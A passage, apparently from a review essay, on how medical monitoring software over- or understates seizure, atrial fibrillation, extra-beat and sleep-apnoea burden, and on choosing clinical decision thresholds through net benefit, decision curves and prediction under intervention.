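It also needs scores that are well calibrated to begin with. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) presents a method that depends less on calibration. It sorts the scores into eight bins with equal numbers of labelled examples, estimates how often positive and negative examples fall into each bin, and finds the range of mixtures of the two that could have produced the new data. Adding a constant to the log-odds of every score made methods with fixed bins less accurate but had no effect on this one.

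Igiraneza and colleagues compared their method with 11 others on tasks such as estimating how many HIV samples resist an antibody. Their method usually gave the narrowest intervals among the methods whose intervals contained the true prevalence often enough, though the method of Saerens and colleagues had slightly smaller errors in several tests. The intervals narrowed as the classifier improved and the labelled set grew. But the calculation assumes that all items are independent, which may be true of samples from different patients. Thousands of consecutive EEG windows from one patient are not independent, so the intervals would be too narrow.

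### Labelling some of the patient's own windows

The most dependable correction is to have an expert label a sample of the patient's own windows. Navine and colleagues divide windows into bins by score, label some from each bin, and weight the results by bin size. They made a separate estimate for each of the two sites where the ʻamakihi lived, and got 77% where the true share was 75% and 18% where it was 24%. Neither estimate depends on scores behaving the same way at different sites.

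In one example, a patient is in seizure 5% of the time and is monitored with the software that gives scores of 90% and 2.5%. If an expert labels 100 randomly chosen windows at each score, the estimated burden has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point. Labelling 200 windows chosen at random without using the scores gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Either way, the expert reviews 33 minutes of EEG instead of 24 hours. The correlation between neighbouring windows is not a problem here because the windows are chosen at random.

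An error of one percentage point is acceptable for telling a burden of 5% from one of 50%, but too large for deciding whether a newborn's burden is above 30 seconds an hour, or 0.8%. So at such low burdens, an expert has to check most or all of the flagged windows and a large sample of the rest.

A calibration based on labels from the first day may also be wrong after a sedative has altered the background EEG, or after treatment has cut the burden from 50% to 5%. When the burden changes, so does the probability of seizure that each score represents. Experts' disagreement over what counts as a seizure also affects the burden estimate.

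## Measured burdens: seizures, irregular heartbeats and sleep apnoea

If the bias formulas are right, software should overstate burden in patients with few events and understate it in patients with many. Validation studies of heart monitors show the overstatement clearly and the understatement less often, partly because few of them include many patients between the extremes. Studies of seizure monitors mostly compare the measured burden with a diagnosis, so they reveal false readings at low burden but not how far off a high reading is.

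### Seizures: ten-second bins and a five-minute burden

*Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care* (Kamousi, Karunakaran and colleagues, 2020) describes how Ceribell's Clarity software works. The software filters each EEG channel and divides it into non-overlapping ten-second bins. It measures the power in each frequency band, the shape and regularity of the waves, and how similar the channels are to each other. It uses these features to label each bin as seizure or not, without giving a probability. The five-minute burden is the percentage of 30 bins labelled as seizure, so it changes in steps of 3.3 percentage points.

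Kamousi and colleagues, some of whom worked for Ceribell, tested an early version of the software on 353 recordings from six American hospitals. At least two neurologists classified each recording by the worst pattern in it. The table compares their classifications with the highest burden the software reported.

| Peak burden | Status epilepticus | Shorter seizures | Highly epileptiform patterns | Normal or slow |
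|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 9 | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| 50–89% | 0 | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| 10–49% | 0 | 3 | 20 | 56 |
| 1–9% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 20 | 157 |
| All | 9 | 8 | 87 | 249 |

(Highly epileptiform patterns are abnormal discharges that fall short of a seizure. Doctors sometimes treat them.)

Of the 249 patients with normal or merely slow brain waves, 92 had a peak burden above zero, and 74 reached the 10% that triggers the first notification. The formula predicts false burden of this kind, and taking the peak of a three-hour recording adds to it. Thirty-three recordings reached 90%. These included the recordings of all nine patients with status epilepticus, and 21 of the other 24 contained highly epileptiform patterns. We can't tell from the table whether a patient who was in seizure for 60% of a period would have had a reading of 60% or 45%.

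The 2026 study by Alsherbini and colleagues used a newer version of Clarity and a stricter definition of electrographic status epilepticus. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society defines it as ten minutes of continuous seizure, or seizures that fill at least 20% of any hour. Burden measured over five minutes is a poor test of either criterion. A single seizure of four and a half minutes raises the burden to 90% without meeting the definition, while twelve one-minute seizures spread evenly over an hour meet the definition but keep the burden at around 20%. Clarity therefore now runs a separate monitor for the definition, and the study counted a recording as flagged if the monitor was positive or the burden reached 90%.

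Eight of the 604 recordings showed status epilepticus, according to a majority of all the experts. The software flagged seven of these and about 36 others, so roughly one flag in six was correct. When Alsherbini and colleagues used panels of three experts as the reference, the software's median sensitivity was 71%, compared with 50% for the experts outside the panel. Its specificity was lower, at 93.9% compared with 98.4%. The software may be more sensitive partly because its threshold for flagging is lower. One expert with a similarly low threshold found all eight cases, with a specificity of 86%.

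Disagreement among the experts doesn't explain all the false alarms. In 582 recordings, at least 80% of the experts agreed on whether the patient had status epilepticus, and they agreed that it was present in only two of these. The software flagged both, but it also flagged 28 of the other 580.

### When the reference is a vote

Between 0.7% and 3.0% of the 604 recordings were judged to show status epilepticus, depending on which three experts voted. If a future version of the software gave a probability of status epilepticus and was calibrated to the panel at one end of that range, its average probability would be wrong by a factor of more than four for the panel at the other end.

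It also matters whether developers calibrate to single readers or to majorities. If each reader independently has a probability q of calling a recording status epilepticus, the probability that at least two of three do so is

3q² − 2q³

This is 10.4% when q is 20% and 89.6% when q is 80%. One program could therefore correctly give a recording 20% while another correctly gives it 10%, even with the same patient and the same experts.

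The most defensible way to read such a number is as a forecast that about 20 in 100 specialists would call this status epilepticus. Researchers can check that forecast by having several experts read each recording. A doctor can't learn from it whether the seizures are injuring the brain, and the experts in this study had neither clinical information nor follow-up to help them judge that.

The best-known evidence linking a specific level of seizure burden to outcomes comes from Payne and colleagues (2014), *Seizure burden is independently associated with short-term outcome in critically ill children*, which followed 259 infants and children on continuous EEG. Neurological decline was much more likely when seizures filled more than 20% (12 minutes) of a child's worst hour. The study was observational, and severe brain injury may cause both more seizures and worse recovery. Few trials have tested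 treatment. In *Treating Rhythmic and Periodic EEG Patterns in Comatose Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, Ruijter, Keijzer and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 172 patients to drugs that suppressed these patterns or to standard care. Outcomes were poor in 90% of the drug group and 92% of the standard-care group. Most patients had periodic discharges rather than clear seizures, so the trial doesn't settle whether treating a high seizure burden improves outcomes.

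### Atrial fibrillation on the wrist

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver irregularly instead of beating. The burden is the share of time the heart spends in this state. Smartwatches estimate it by shining light into the skin and timing the pulse. Researchers usually check these estimates against recordings from an ECG patch or a Holter monitor, which is a portable ECG recorder.

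FDA's *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* for the Apple Watch provides the most informative check by level of burden. In 280 people, the watch's estimates of weekly burden averaged 0.67 percentage points higher than the ECG patch's. The limits of agreement, the range expected to contain about 95% of individual differences, ran from −11.4 to +12.8 points.

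| Burden by ECG patch | People | Average error of the watch, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 175 | +1.51 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Up to 33% | 26 | +1.17 (0.05 to 2.29) |
| 33–95% | 6 | +2.06 (−1.28 to 5.40) |
| Above 95% | 72 | −0.86 (−1.52 to −0.20) |

The errors at the lowest and highest burdens have the predicted signs, but only the error at the lowest burden is close to the predicted size. Apple's *Atrial Fibrillation History Feature Instructions for Use* gives the classifier a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 98.8%. These figures imply an error of +1.2 points in people without atrial fibrillation and about −7 points in people who have it all the time, far from the −0.86 observed in the latter group. Perhaps the classifier's misses were concentrated in people with intermittent episodes, or the software processes its classifications further before it calculates the burden.

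FDA calls the differences between the watch and the patch negligible across these levels of burden. For a person with no atrial fibrillation, though, an error of 1.5 points amounts to about two and a half hours in a week of constant wear. The study also provides very little evidence about intermediate burdens, since nearly nine in ten people had either no atrial fibrillation or almost continuous atrial fibrillation. The groups add up to 279 people, not 280, and their average error is +0.88 points, compared with +0.67 overall. One missing person whose burden the watch underestimated by some 57 points would explain the difference. Without that person, the limits of agreement would be roughly −9 to +10.

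Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Photoplethysmography-Based Machine Learning Approaches for Atrial Fibrillation Burden*, give the clearest example of errors that cancel across a group but not within individual patients. They compared a Huawei watch with a 24-hour Holter, minute by minute, in 145 patients. By their counts, the Holter showed atrial fibrillation in 27.3% of all minutes and the watch in 26.6%, but the median burden per patient was 0.2% by Holter and 4.0% by watch. The same counts give the watch a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 97.2%. With those values, the formula predicts a measured burden of 2.9% for a patient whose true burden is 0.2%. This explains most of the error, and false positives that cluster in certain patients may explain the rest.

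Other studies report similar average agreement. A study by Zhao and collaborators, described in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, found a mean difference of −0.59 points, with limits of agreement from −7.9 to +6.7. *Wearable Devices for Quantifying Atrial Fibrillation Burden* (Anagnostopoulos, Vrachatis and colleagues, 2025) pooled six studies with 448 patients and found a mean error of +1 point, with a 95% interval from −4 to +7. That interval is for the average error, so an individual patient's error may fall outside it. All but one of the studies measured the error only in patients who had atrial fibrillation during the recording, which leaves out the people in whom false burden matters most. In the worst study, half the recordings were unreadable.

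The expected false burden also depends on the software and the data. In *Multi-Window Temporal Analysis for Enhanced Arrhythmia Classification*, Wang, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) fixed the sensitivity for atrial fibrillation at 90%. When 30-second ECG windows were read one at a time, specificity ranged from 72% to 98%, so a person without the condition would have a false burden of 2% to 28%. Reading many consecutive windows together raised specificity to 96.7–99.8%, which cuts the false burden to 0.2–3.3%.

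### Strokes, blood thinners and the length of an episode

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues cite several studies that link atrial fibrillation burden to harm. In one, each additional hour of atrial fibrillation was associated with a 3% higher risk of stroke. In another, each 10-percentage-point rise in burden was associated with 9% more new heart failure and 5% more deaths. A third linked even burdens above 0.1% to greater use of health care. These are associations, and most of the evidence comes from people with pacemakers or implanted defibrillators, who tend to have other illnesses. A burden of 0.1% is about ten minutes a week, far less than an Apple Watch reports on average for someone whose true burden is zero.

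Two randomised trials tested whether anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots) help people whose only sign of atrial fibrillation is a recording from an implanted device. NOAH-AFNET 6 (2023) enrolled 2,536 people aged 65 or over with episodes of at least six minutes. Cardiovascular death, stroke or another arterial clot occurred in 3.2% a year on edoxaban and 4.0% on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. Death or major bleeding was more common on the drug, at 5.9% against 4.5% a year. The investigators stopped the trial early.

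ARTESiA (2023) enrolled 4,012 people whose episodes lasted between six minutes and 24 hours, and followed them for an average of three and a half years. Stroke or another arterial clot occurred in 0.78% a year on apixaban and 1.24% on aspirin. For every 1,000 people treated for a year, apixaban led to between four and five fewer of these events and about eight more major bleeds, counting only bleeds that occurred while people were taking the drug. The trials conflict less than they appear to, because NOAH-AFNET 6 was shorter and counted cardiovascular deaths that an anticoagulant may not prevent. A later pooled analysis found that anticoagulants reduced ischaemic strokes by about a third and increased major bleeding by about 60%.

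Both trials randomised the drug, so they show what treatment does in people with brief episodes, but they were not designed to find the duration at which it becomes worthwhile. The 2023 American guideline nevertheless sets duration thresholds, which it combines with CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a stroke score based on age, sex and other illnesses. Under that guideline, anticoagulation is reasonable for device-detected episodes of 24 hours or more with a score of at least 2, and possibly reasonable for episodes between five minutes and 24 hours with a score of at least 3. It recommends against anticoagulation for shorter episodes unless there is another reason for it. The 2024 European guideline has no duration thresholds, and under it doctors may consider treatment when the risk of clots is raised and the risk of bleeding isn't high.

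### Extra heartbeats

Extra beats can start in the heart's lower chambers (ventricular) or above them (supraventricular), and their burden is their share of all heartbeats. Kim (2026), in *Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway*, tested a classifier on 973 chest-patch recordings, each about 70 minutes long, from 493 people. Its training data had equal numbers of four types of beat, but nearly 99% of the beats in the patch recordings were normal.

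Kim also tested a version that adapts to each person. It uses the first five minutes of a recording to learn what that person's normal beats look like, then shifts its templates for normal and supraventricular beats to match. It leaves the ventricular template unchanged, because ventricular beats spread through the heart by a different route. With Kim's counts of correct and wrong labels, we can compare the measured burdens with those the formula predicts.

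| Type of extra beat and version | True burden | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular, unadapted | 0.88% | 2.0% | 1.83% |
| Ventricular, adapted | 0.88% | 1.1% | 1.07% |
| Supraventricular, unadapted | 0.67% | 2.8% | 2.86% |
| Supraventricular, adapted | 0.67% | 1.9% | 1.94% |

The averages across recordings agree closely in all four rows. In individual recordings, the adapted version's error in ventricular burden had a mean of 0.68 percentage points but a median of only 0.05, so a minority of recordings accounted for most of the total error. Adaptation helped mainly by reducing false positives. It cut the share of normal beats misclassified as ventricular from 1.2% to 0.4%, while sensitivity fell slightly, from 75.5% to 73.5%.

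Almost all of the gain came from fitting each person separately. When Kim replaced the personal adjustment with one based on everyone else who wore the patch, only 3.5% of the improvement in classification remained. This supports the earlier point that correcting a patient's burden requires the specificity measured in that patient. Kim left out the quarter of beats that the annotators couldn't classify, so performance on a complete recording may be worse.

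Cardiologists worry about burdens much higher than these averages. Kang, Wacker and Kang (2026), in *Dynamic heart rate variability for classification of arrhythmia burden*, cite earlier studies that associate a ventricular burden of about 10% or more with a reversible weakening of the heart. They can't test this cut-off against outcomes themselves, because their data are half-hour recordings from 43 people, ten of whom were above it. If Kim's adapted classifier kept the same accuracy at such burdens, its reading for a person with a true burden of 10% would be about 7.8%.

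### Sleep apnoea

The apnoea–hypopnoea index measures the burden of sleep apnoea as the number of times per hour of sleep that breathing stops or becomes shallow for at least ten seconds. Doctors usually call an index of 5 to 14 mild, 15 to 29 moderate, and 30 or more severe.

WatchPAT, a long-established wearable, estimates the index from a wrist unit and a finger probe that senses changes in the arteries. *Diagnosis of Obstructive Sleep Apnea by Peripheral Arterial Tonometry* (Yalamanchali et al., 2013) pooled 14 studies with 909 patients and found a correlation of 0.89 between the device's readings and overnight tests in a sleep laboratory, which is good evidence that the device ranks people well. But a correlation, like the AUC, would stay the same if the device halved every reading, so it can't show whether a reading of 15 events an hour corresponds to 15 in the laboratory.

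The sleep apnoea index is the number of events per hour of sleep, so it depends on how the hours are counted. Someone who has 90 events in six hours of sleep has an index of 15, which is moderate. If a device can't tell sleep from waking and divides the same 90 events by eight hours in bed, the index is about 11, which is mild.

Even sleep laboratories can get different results from the same recording if they use different scoring rules. *The new AASM criteria for scoring hypopneas* (Ruehland et al., 2009) compared three sets of rules on the same 328 sleep recordings. The median apnoea-hypopnoea index was 25, 15 or 8 events per hour, depending mostly on how large a fall in oxygen the rules required before a shallow breath counted.

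*Sleep-Disordered Breathing and Mortality* (Punjabi and colleagues, 2009) followed 6,441 adults for about eight years. After adjustment for other risks, death rates were 46% higher in people with an apnoea–hypopnoea index of 30 or more than in those without apnoea. It has been harder to show that treatment prolongs life. The SAVE trial (2016) randomly assigned 2,717 people with apnoea and existing cardiovascular disease to a breathing mask or to usual care alone. Serious cardiovascular events were about as common with the mask (17.0%) as without it (15.4%). People wore the mask for only about three hours a night, so the trial is weak evidence about what full treatment would do.

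### Moving a cut-off to another device

A cut-off set using one device can select different people on another, even if both devices are good. The simulation study *Wearable smartwatches for atrial fibrillation detection and burden estimation after ablation* applied several methods to the same implanted-monitor data from 346 patients who had had a procedure to stop atrial fibrillation. After a year, 53% were free of abnormal atrial rhythms according to the implanted monitors. In the simulation, the figure was 61% with Apple's burden algorithm, 67% with its alert algorithm, 70% with Fitbit's algorithm and 93% with three separate 24-hour ECGs during the year.

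The two Apple algorithms share one classifier. Apple set it to a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 98.8% for estimating burden, and to 85.5% and 99.6% for alerts. By the formula, a person with a true burden of 5% would have a measured burden of 5.8% at the first setting and 4.7% at the second. A rule to act at a measured burden of 5% would therefore include this person at the first setting but not at the second, and Apple chose the settings for other purposes. Apple states that the burden feature isn't meant to guide changes in treatment.

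Cut-offs based on episode length are even less reliable, because one missed minute can split an episode in two. In the Huawei study, 40 of the 145 patients were in atrial fibrillation for the full 24 hours, so a quarter of all patients had a burden of 100% by Holter, even when Wang, Liu and colleagues counted only episodes longer than an hour. The corresponding burden by watch was 29%. If a watch had a sensitivity of 90% for each minute and its misses were independent, it would have about a 0.2% chance of getting through even one hour without a miss. It would almost never record the unbroken 24 hours in the American guideline unless its software bridged short gaps, which would also join episodes that were really separate.

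The same percentage burden can come from episodes of different lengths. One 24-hour episode takes up 14% of a week, as do 24 one-hour episodes. Burden also depends on whether it is measured as a share of time or a share of days. In *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation*, patients took a 30-second ECG every day, and extra ones when they had symptoms or the watch advised it. Someone with ten minutes of atrial fibrillation a day has a burden of 0.7% by time, but up to 100% by days if the ECGs catch it.

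Implanted monitors are the usual reference because they record continuously for years, whereas short recordings can miss much of the burden. The 2026 review *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation* notes that the evidence for wearables still consists largely of validation studies, and that few studies follow patients to an outcome. Implanted monitors also produce errors, and Wang, Haverkamp and Strodthoff cite a study in which almost 60% of transmissions from implanted loop recorders were false alarms.

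To carry a cut-off over to a new device, researchers need to record the same patients with both devices and find the new device's reading that corresponds to the old cut-off. This corrects the average error but not the scatter in individual readings. The Apple study's limits of agreement, taken at face value, mean that a watch reading of 14% is compatible with a true burden of about 1% to 25%.

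## Decision thresholds and the risk they need

Matching a new device's readings to an old cut-off preserves the reasoning behind that cut-off, good or bad. Many medical cut-offs come from convention or a statistical rule, but a decision threshold should weigh the harm of treating people who don't need treatment against the benefit of treating people who do.

### Weighing harm against benefit

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out the standard comparison, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*. A patient has a disease with probability p. B is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off treatment leaves a patient who doesn't have the disease. Treating is better on average when

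p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If B is nine times H, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Treating 100 patients who each have a 10% risk helps ten of them by nine units each and harms 90 by one unit each, so the total benefit equals the total harm.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, which varies widely between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a study of how clinicians weigh harm and benefit, describes two extreme cases. Doctors may treat for malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung.

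The formula assumes that the doctor has to decide without any further test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) added the option of testing first in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, which gives two thresholds. If T is the harm of the test itself, they are:

test above: ((1 − specificity) × H + T) ÷ ((1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B)

treat without testing above: (specificity × H − T) ÷ (specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B)

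If B = 9, H = 1, T = 0.05 and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the thresholds are 3% and 44%. A patient with a 20% risk is well above the simple threshold of 10% but between these two, so the doctor should use the test before treating.

### Cut-offs with no harms or benefits in them

Developers often choose the cut-off that classifies the most patients correctly. This treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, so the best cut-off for a calibrated model is 50%, whatever the disease.

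Another common choice of threshold maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In a group of 10 ill and 990 healthy people, one missed case lowers sensitivity by 0.1, and it takes 99 false alarms to lower specificity by as much. Maximising the index therefore weights a missed case 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of 1%. With a calibrated model, the Youden cut-off equals the prevalence, so it would be 30% in a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, although the treatment and its side effects are the same.

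A third method is to fix the sensitivity. Lee and Chon (2026), in *AF-Mamba*, trained a network to predict atrial fibrillation an hour before it starts. To reflect clinical priorities, they set the cut-off at 90% sensitivity in their validation data. In the test data, sensitivity was 88.9% and specificity 94.3% for each one-hour window. At that specificity, a person with a normal rhythm would get about 1.4 false alerts a day. That may be acceptable if an alert only prompts the wearer to record an ECG, but not if it prompts them to take a drug. Lee and Chon also counted false alerts at other cut-offs, and a doctor would need these counts to compare cut-offs.

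### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the threshold formula into a way of scoring models. For n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

A threshold of 20% has odds of 0.25, so four unnecessary treatments offset the benefit of one correct one. The table applies this weighting to 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom have the event. The last row shows the same model with inflated predicted risks.

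| Strategy | Treated | With the event | Without | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | −0.125 |
| Model | 120 | 50 | 70 | +0.0325 |
| Model that overestimates | 400 | 70 | 330 | −0.0125 |

A net benefit of 0.0325 is equivalent to treating 32.5 patients with the event per 1,000 and nobody else. A perfect model would have a net benefit of 0.10, equal to the prevalence. This model loses 0.05 from missed events and 0.0175 from false positives.

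The version that overestimates risk finds 20 more events, but it also leads the hospital to treat 260 more people who don't have an event. Those extra treatments cancel out the benefit of 65 true positives. The hospital would do worse using this version than treating nobody.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, explains such results by rewriting the formula:

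net benefit = share flagged ÷ (1 − t) × (event rate among those flagged − t)

The original model flags 12% of patients, and 41.7% of those have the event, so its net benefit is 0.12/0.8 × 0.217 = 0.0325. The inflated version flags 40%, but only 17.5% of those have the event. Its net benefit is negative because 17.5% is below the 20% risk at which treatment starts to be worthwhile.

Likewise, a model beats treating everyone only if the event rate among patients it does *not* flag is below the threshold. Both versions meet this condition, with rates of 5.7% and 5%. Underestimating risk can cause a model to fail it, especially when the threshold is low. Suppose the threshold for these patients were 5%, and a version that underestimated risk flagged 200 people, 55 of whom had the event. Of the 800 left untreated, 45 (5.6%) would have the event. The net benefit would be 0.047, compared with 0.053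 for treating everyone.

Van Calster and colleagues showed that moderate calibration guarantees that neither failure happens on average. Hoessly adds that this guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups. In one example, a model gives each of 50 men and 50 women a risk of either 80% or 20%, and the treatment threshold is 50%. Both risks are right on average across the 100 patients, but the ten men at 80% have a true risk of 40%, and the ten women at 20% have a true risk of 60%. As a result, using the model is worse than treating nobody among the men and worse than treating everybody among the women.

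### Decision curves and their critics

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit at every plausible threshold, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two models for men who might need a prostate biopsy. One had an AUC of 0.67 and some miscalibration, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. The curves showed that neither model had a higher net benefit than performing a biopsy on every man unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would wait for a risk that high before having a biopsy.

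In a 2019 guide, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg argue that a model is of no use for decisions without a threshold, even if people object that nobody knows the right one. A man who learns that his risk is 40% has to know whether that is high enough for a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio of harm to benefit as typically subjective and different for each clinician and patient, but they don't have to agree on a threshold to use the same curve. Someone with young children may choose a low threshold, and an older man who dislikes invasive procedures a higher one, and each can read off the net benefit at his own. For prostate biopsy, the guide stops the curve at 20%, because it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold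 has no basis in real harms and benefits. Saying which thresholds are reasonable is therefore the most important step, and a paper that only plots the curve from 0% to 100% omits it.

Statisticians disagree more sharply about uncertainty. Several groups have proposed confidence intervals and p-values for net benefit, and Hoessly advises showing confidence bands. In 2023, Vickers and colleagues argued against requiring statistical significance, using the example of a model tested on 600 men, a quarter of whom had high-grade prostate cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit was 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for giving every man a biopsy. The difference is equivalent to avoiding nine biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer, but its p-value was 0.058. To show a significant benefit at a threshold of 7.5%, the study would have needed about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would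 probably have been too few. Uncertainty is a reason for more research, but a doctor has to decide now whether to order a biopsy, and should use the model if the present evidence favors it.

That is convincing for a doctor who already has the model and a patient waiting, but less so for a hospital deciding whether to buy software, because the hospital can wait and the formula leaves out cost and staff time. The 2019 guide describes a partial remedy, in which researchers ask how many patients they would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If the number is 100, the net benefit of the model in the table drops from 0.0325 to 0.0225.

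The threshold rule also assumes calibrated scores, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) points out. The inflated model ranks patients exactly as the original does, so a higher cut-off on its scale would select the same 120 people. By design, net benefit doesn't adjust the cut-off in this way, so it underrates software that only raises an alert at a cut-off its developers can change.

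### Where real thresholds come from

For a preventive drug, the threshold depends on how much the drug lowers the risk. The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues imagines a drug that reduces heart attacks by 10% in relative terms and causes a serious side effect in 1% of people. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug is worth taking at a risk of 10% or more, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug reduced heart attacks by 20%, the threshold would be 5%. In general,

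threshold = harm of treatment ÷ relative risk reduction

The result agrees with H/(H + B) if B is the benefit minus the drug's own harm. In the first case, H is 1 and B is 10 − 1 = 9.

Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for the patient's values. Someone who minds the side effect half as much as a heart attack would have a threshold of 5% instead of 10%. They also distinguish the probability of having a disease from the probability of the event it causes. If a quarter of people with the disease would have the event, an event risk of 10% corresponds to a 40% probability of disease. Applying a threshold for one to a prediction of the other would therefore be a serious mistake. Published thresholds aren't always derived this way. For repeat blood clots, many guidelines call a five-year risk above 30% high, 15% intermediate and 3% or less low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell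 where these figures came from.

The current American thresholds for statins come from the 2026 guideline, which Khan and Eaton summarise in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. The guideline uses the PREVENT-ASCVD equations to predict heart attacks and strokes. It recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and describes them as reasonable from 3%, after a discussion with the patient. For adults aged 30 to 59 with a ten-year risk below 3%, a statin is reasonable if their 30-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL cholesterol is between 160 and 189 mg/dL.

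According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), the 3% threshold comes from trials in people without heart disease, in which the benefits of statins exceeded the potential harms when at least 3% of people had an event within ten years. The reference publisher EBSCO notes that the evidence is mainly a large meta-analysis, with no new trials. If a statin lowers risk by a quarter, it prevents 7.5 events per 1,000 people at a risk of 3%. A 3% threshold then implies that ten years of side effects and daily pills for 1,000 people are about as bad as 7.5 heart attacks or strokes.

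The choice of 3% also reflects a change of calculator. The new equations give risks about 40% to 50% lower than the old equations did, and about as many American adults reach 3% with the new equations as reached 5% with the old ones. A threshold is therefore safe to use only with a calibrated model or with the model it was chosen for.

Small changes in a threshold can affect millions of people. Manrai and co-authors (2026) estimate that the firm recommendation covers 3.0 million fewer American adults than before, but that including everyone for whom a statin is "reasonable" adds 20.8 million, mostly because of their 30-year risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a similar estimate of nearly 25 million newly eligible adults.

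Two thresholds for five-year breast cancer risk, 1.7% and 3.0%, have different origins. The lower one began as an entry rule for an American trial of tamoxifen, which reported its results in 1998. Women aged 35 to 59 could join if the Gail model estimated their risk at 1.66% or more, roughly the average for a 60-year-old. Tamoxifen about halved the number of invasive breast cancers but increased womb cancers and blood clots. The 1.7% threshold therefore reflects who took part in the trial, not the risk at which benefit begins to exceed harm. The 3.0% threshold is closer to that point, since the US Preventive Services Task Force (2019) names it as a level at which such drugs are likely to do women more good than harm. Halving the risk prevents 15 cancers per 1,000 women over five years at 3%, but only eight or nine at 1.7%.

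The 1.7% cut-off can seem oddly low with a newer model. It would select at least half of the mammograms in the Allix5 study, where even the fifth of the ten risk groups had an average predicted risk of 1.99%.

### The risk without treatment

All these formulas need the patient's risk *without* the treatment, because that is the risk the treatment would reduce. Few models are built to estimate it. Most learn from the records of patients whose doctors were already treating them, so a low prediction can mean either that the patient is in little danger or that similar patients usually get an effective treatment.

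In the next example, a hospital has always given a drug to its severe cases and never to its mild ones. The drug cuts the risk of death by two thirds in both groups.

| Patients | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Past practice | Death rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 24% | 8% | All treated | 8% |
| 100 mild | 12% | 4% | None treated | 12% |

A model trained on these records predicts 8% for severe cases and 12% for mild ones, and both numbers are perfectly calibrated. If the hospital gives the drug to everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it will treat the mild cases and stop treating the severe ones, and deaths will rise from 20 to 28. With a model of untreated risk, the hospital would have treated both groups, and there would have been 12 deaths.

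Net benefit does not detect this problem. If the model flags a high-risk patient in the validation data whose treatment prevented the event, the formula counts a false positive.

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) call such problems "causal blind spots" in *The risks of risk assessment*. The remedy is *prediction under intervention*, which means estimating the risk under a stated treatment. A model might estimate a patient's risk at 24% without the drug and 8% with it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) writes these two risks as E[Y(0) | X] and E[Y(1) | X], the expected outcomes without and with treatment for someone with recorded features X.

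The treatment assumed in a risk estimate has to be stated precisely. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which uses statins as its example, distinguishes the risk under no statin treatment from the risk under a strategy of "do nothing". If doing nothing means continuing a patient's current treatment, the two risks differ for anyone who already takes a statin.

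Estimating either number is harder than ordinary prediction. Randomised trials give the cleanest data but are often too small or record too little about each patient. With ordinary hospital records, researchers have to assume that patients with the same recorded features were in effect randomly assigned to treatment. The assumption fails if doctors chose treatments based on something that isn't in the record, such as how ill a patient looked.

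Checking calibration is harder too, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. The statin study uses an assumed statin effect to estimate when each person who started a statin would have had an event without it, then measures calibration against those adjusted times. An error in the assumed effect would therefore distort the measured calibration.

### Risk is not the same as expected benefit

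Even a correct estimate of a patient's risk without treatment doesn't show how much the patient would gain from treatment. If treatment would lower one patient's risk from 30% to 28% and another's from 10% to 5%, the second patient would benefit more despite starting at a lower risk. Under a rule based on expected benefit, clinicians treat a patient when the difference between the risks with and without treatment is large enough.

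A risk threshold often selects the same people as a benefit threshold. It does so when a treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. If a drug halves every patient's risk, for example, those with the highest risk gain the most. Djulbegovic and colleagues assume that most treatments work roughly this way. This is a fair assumption for many preventive drugs, probably including statins, but it can fail badly when a disease has types that respond differently to treatment.

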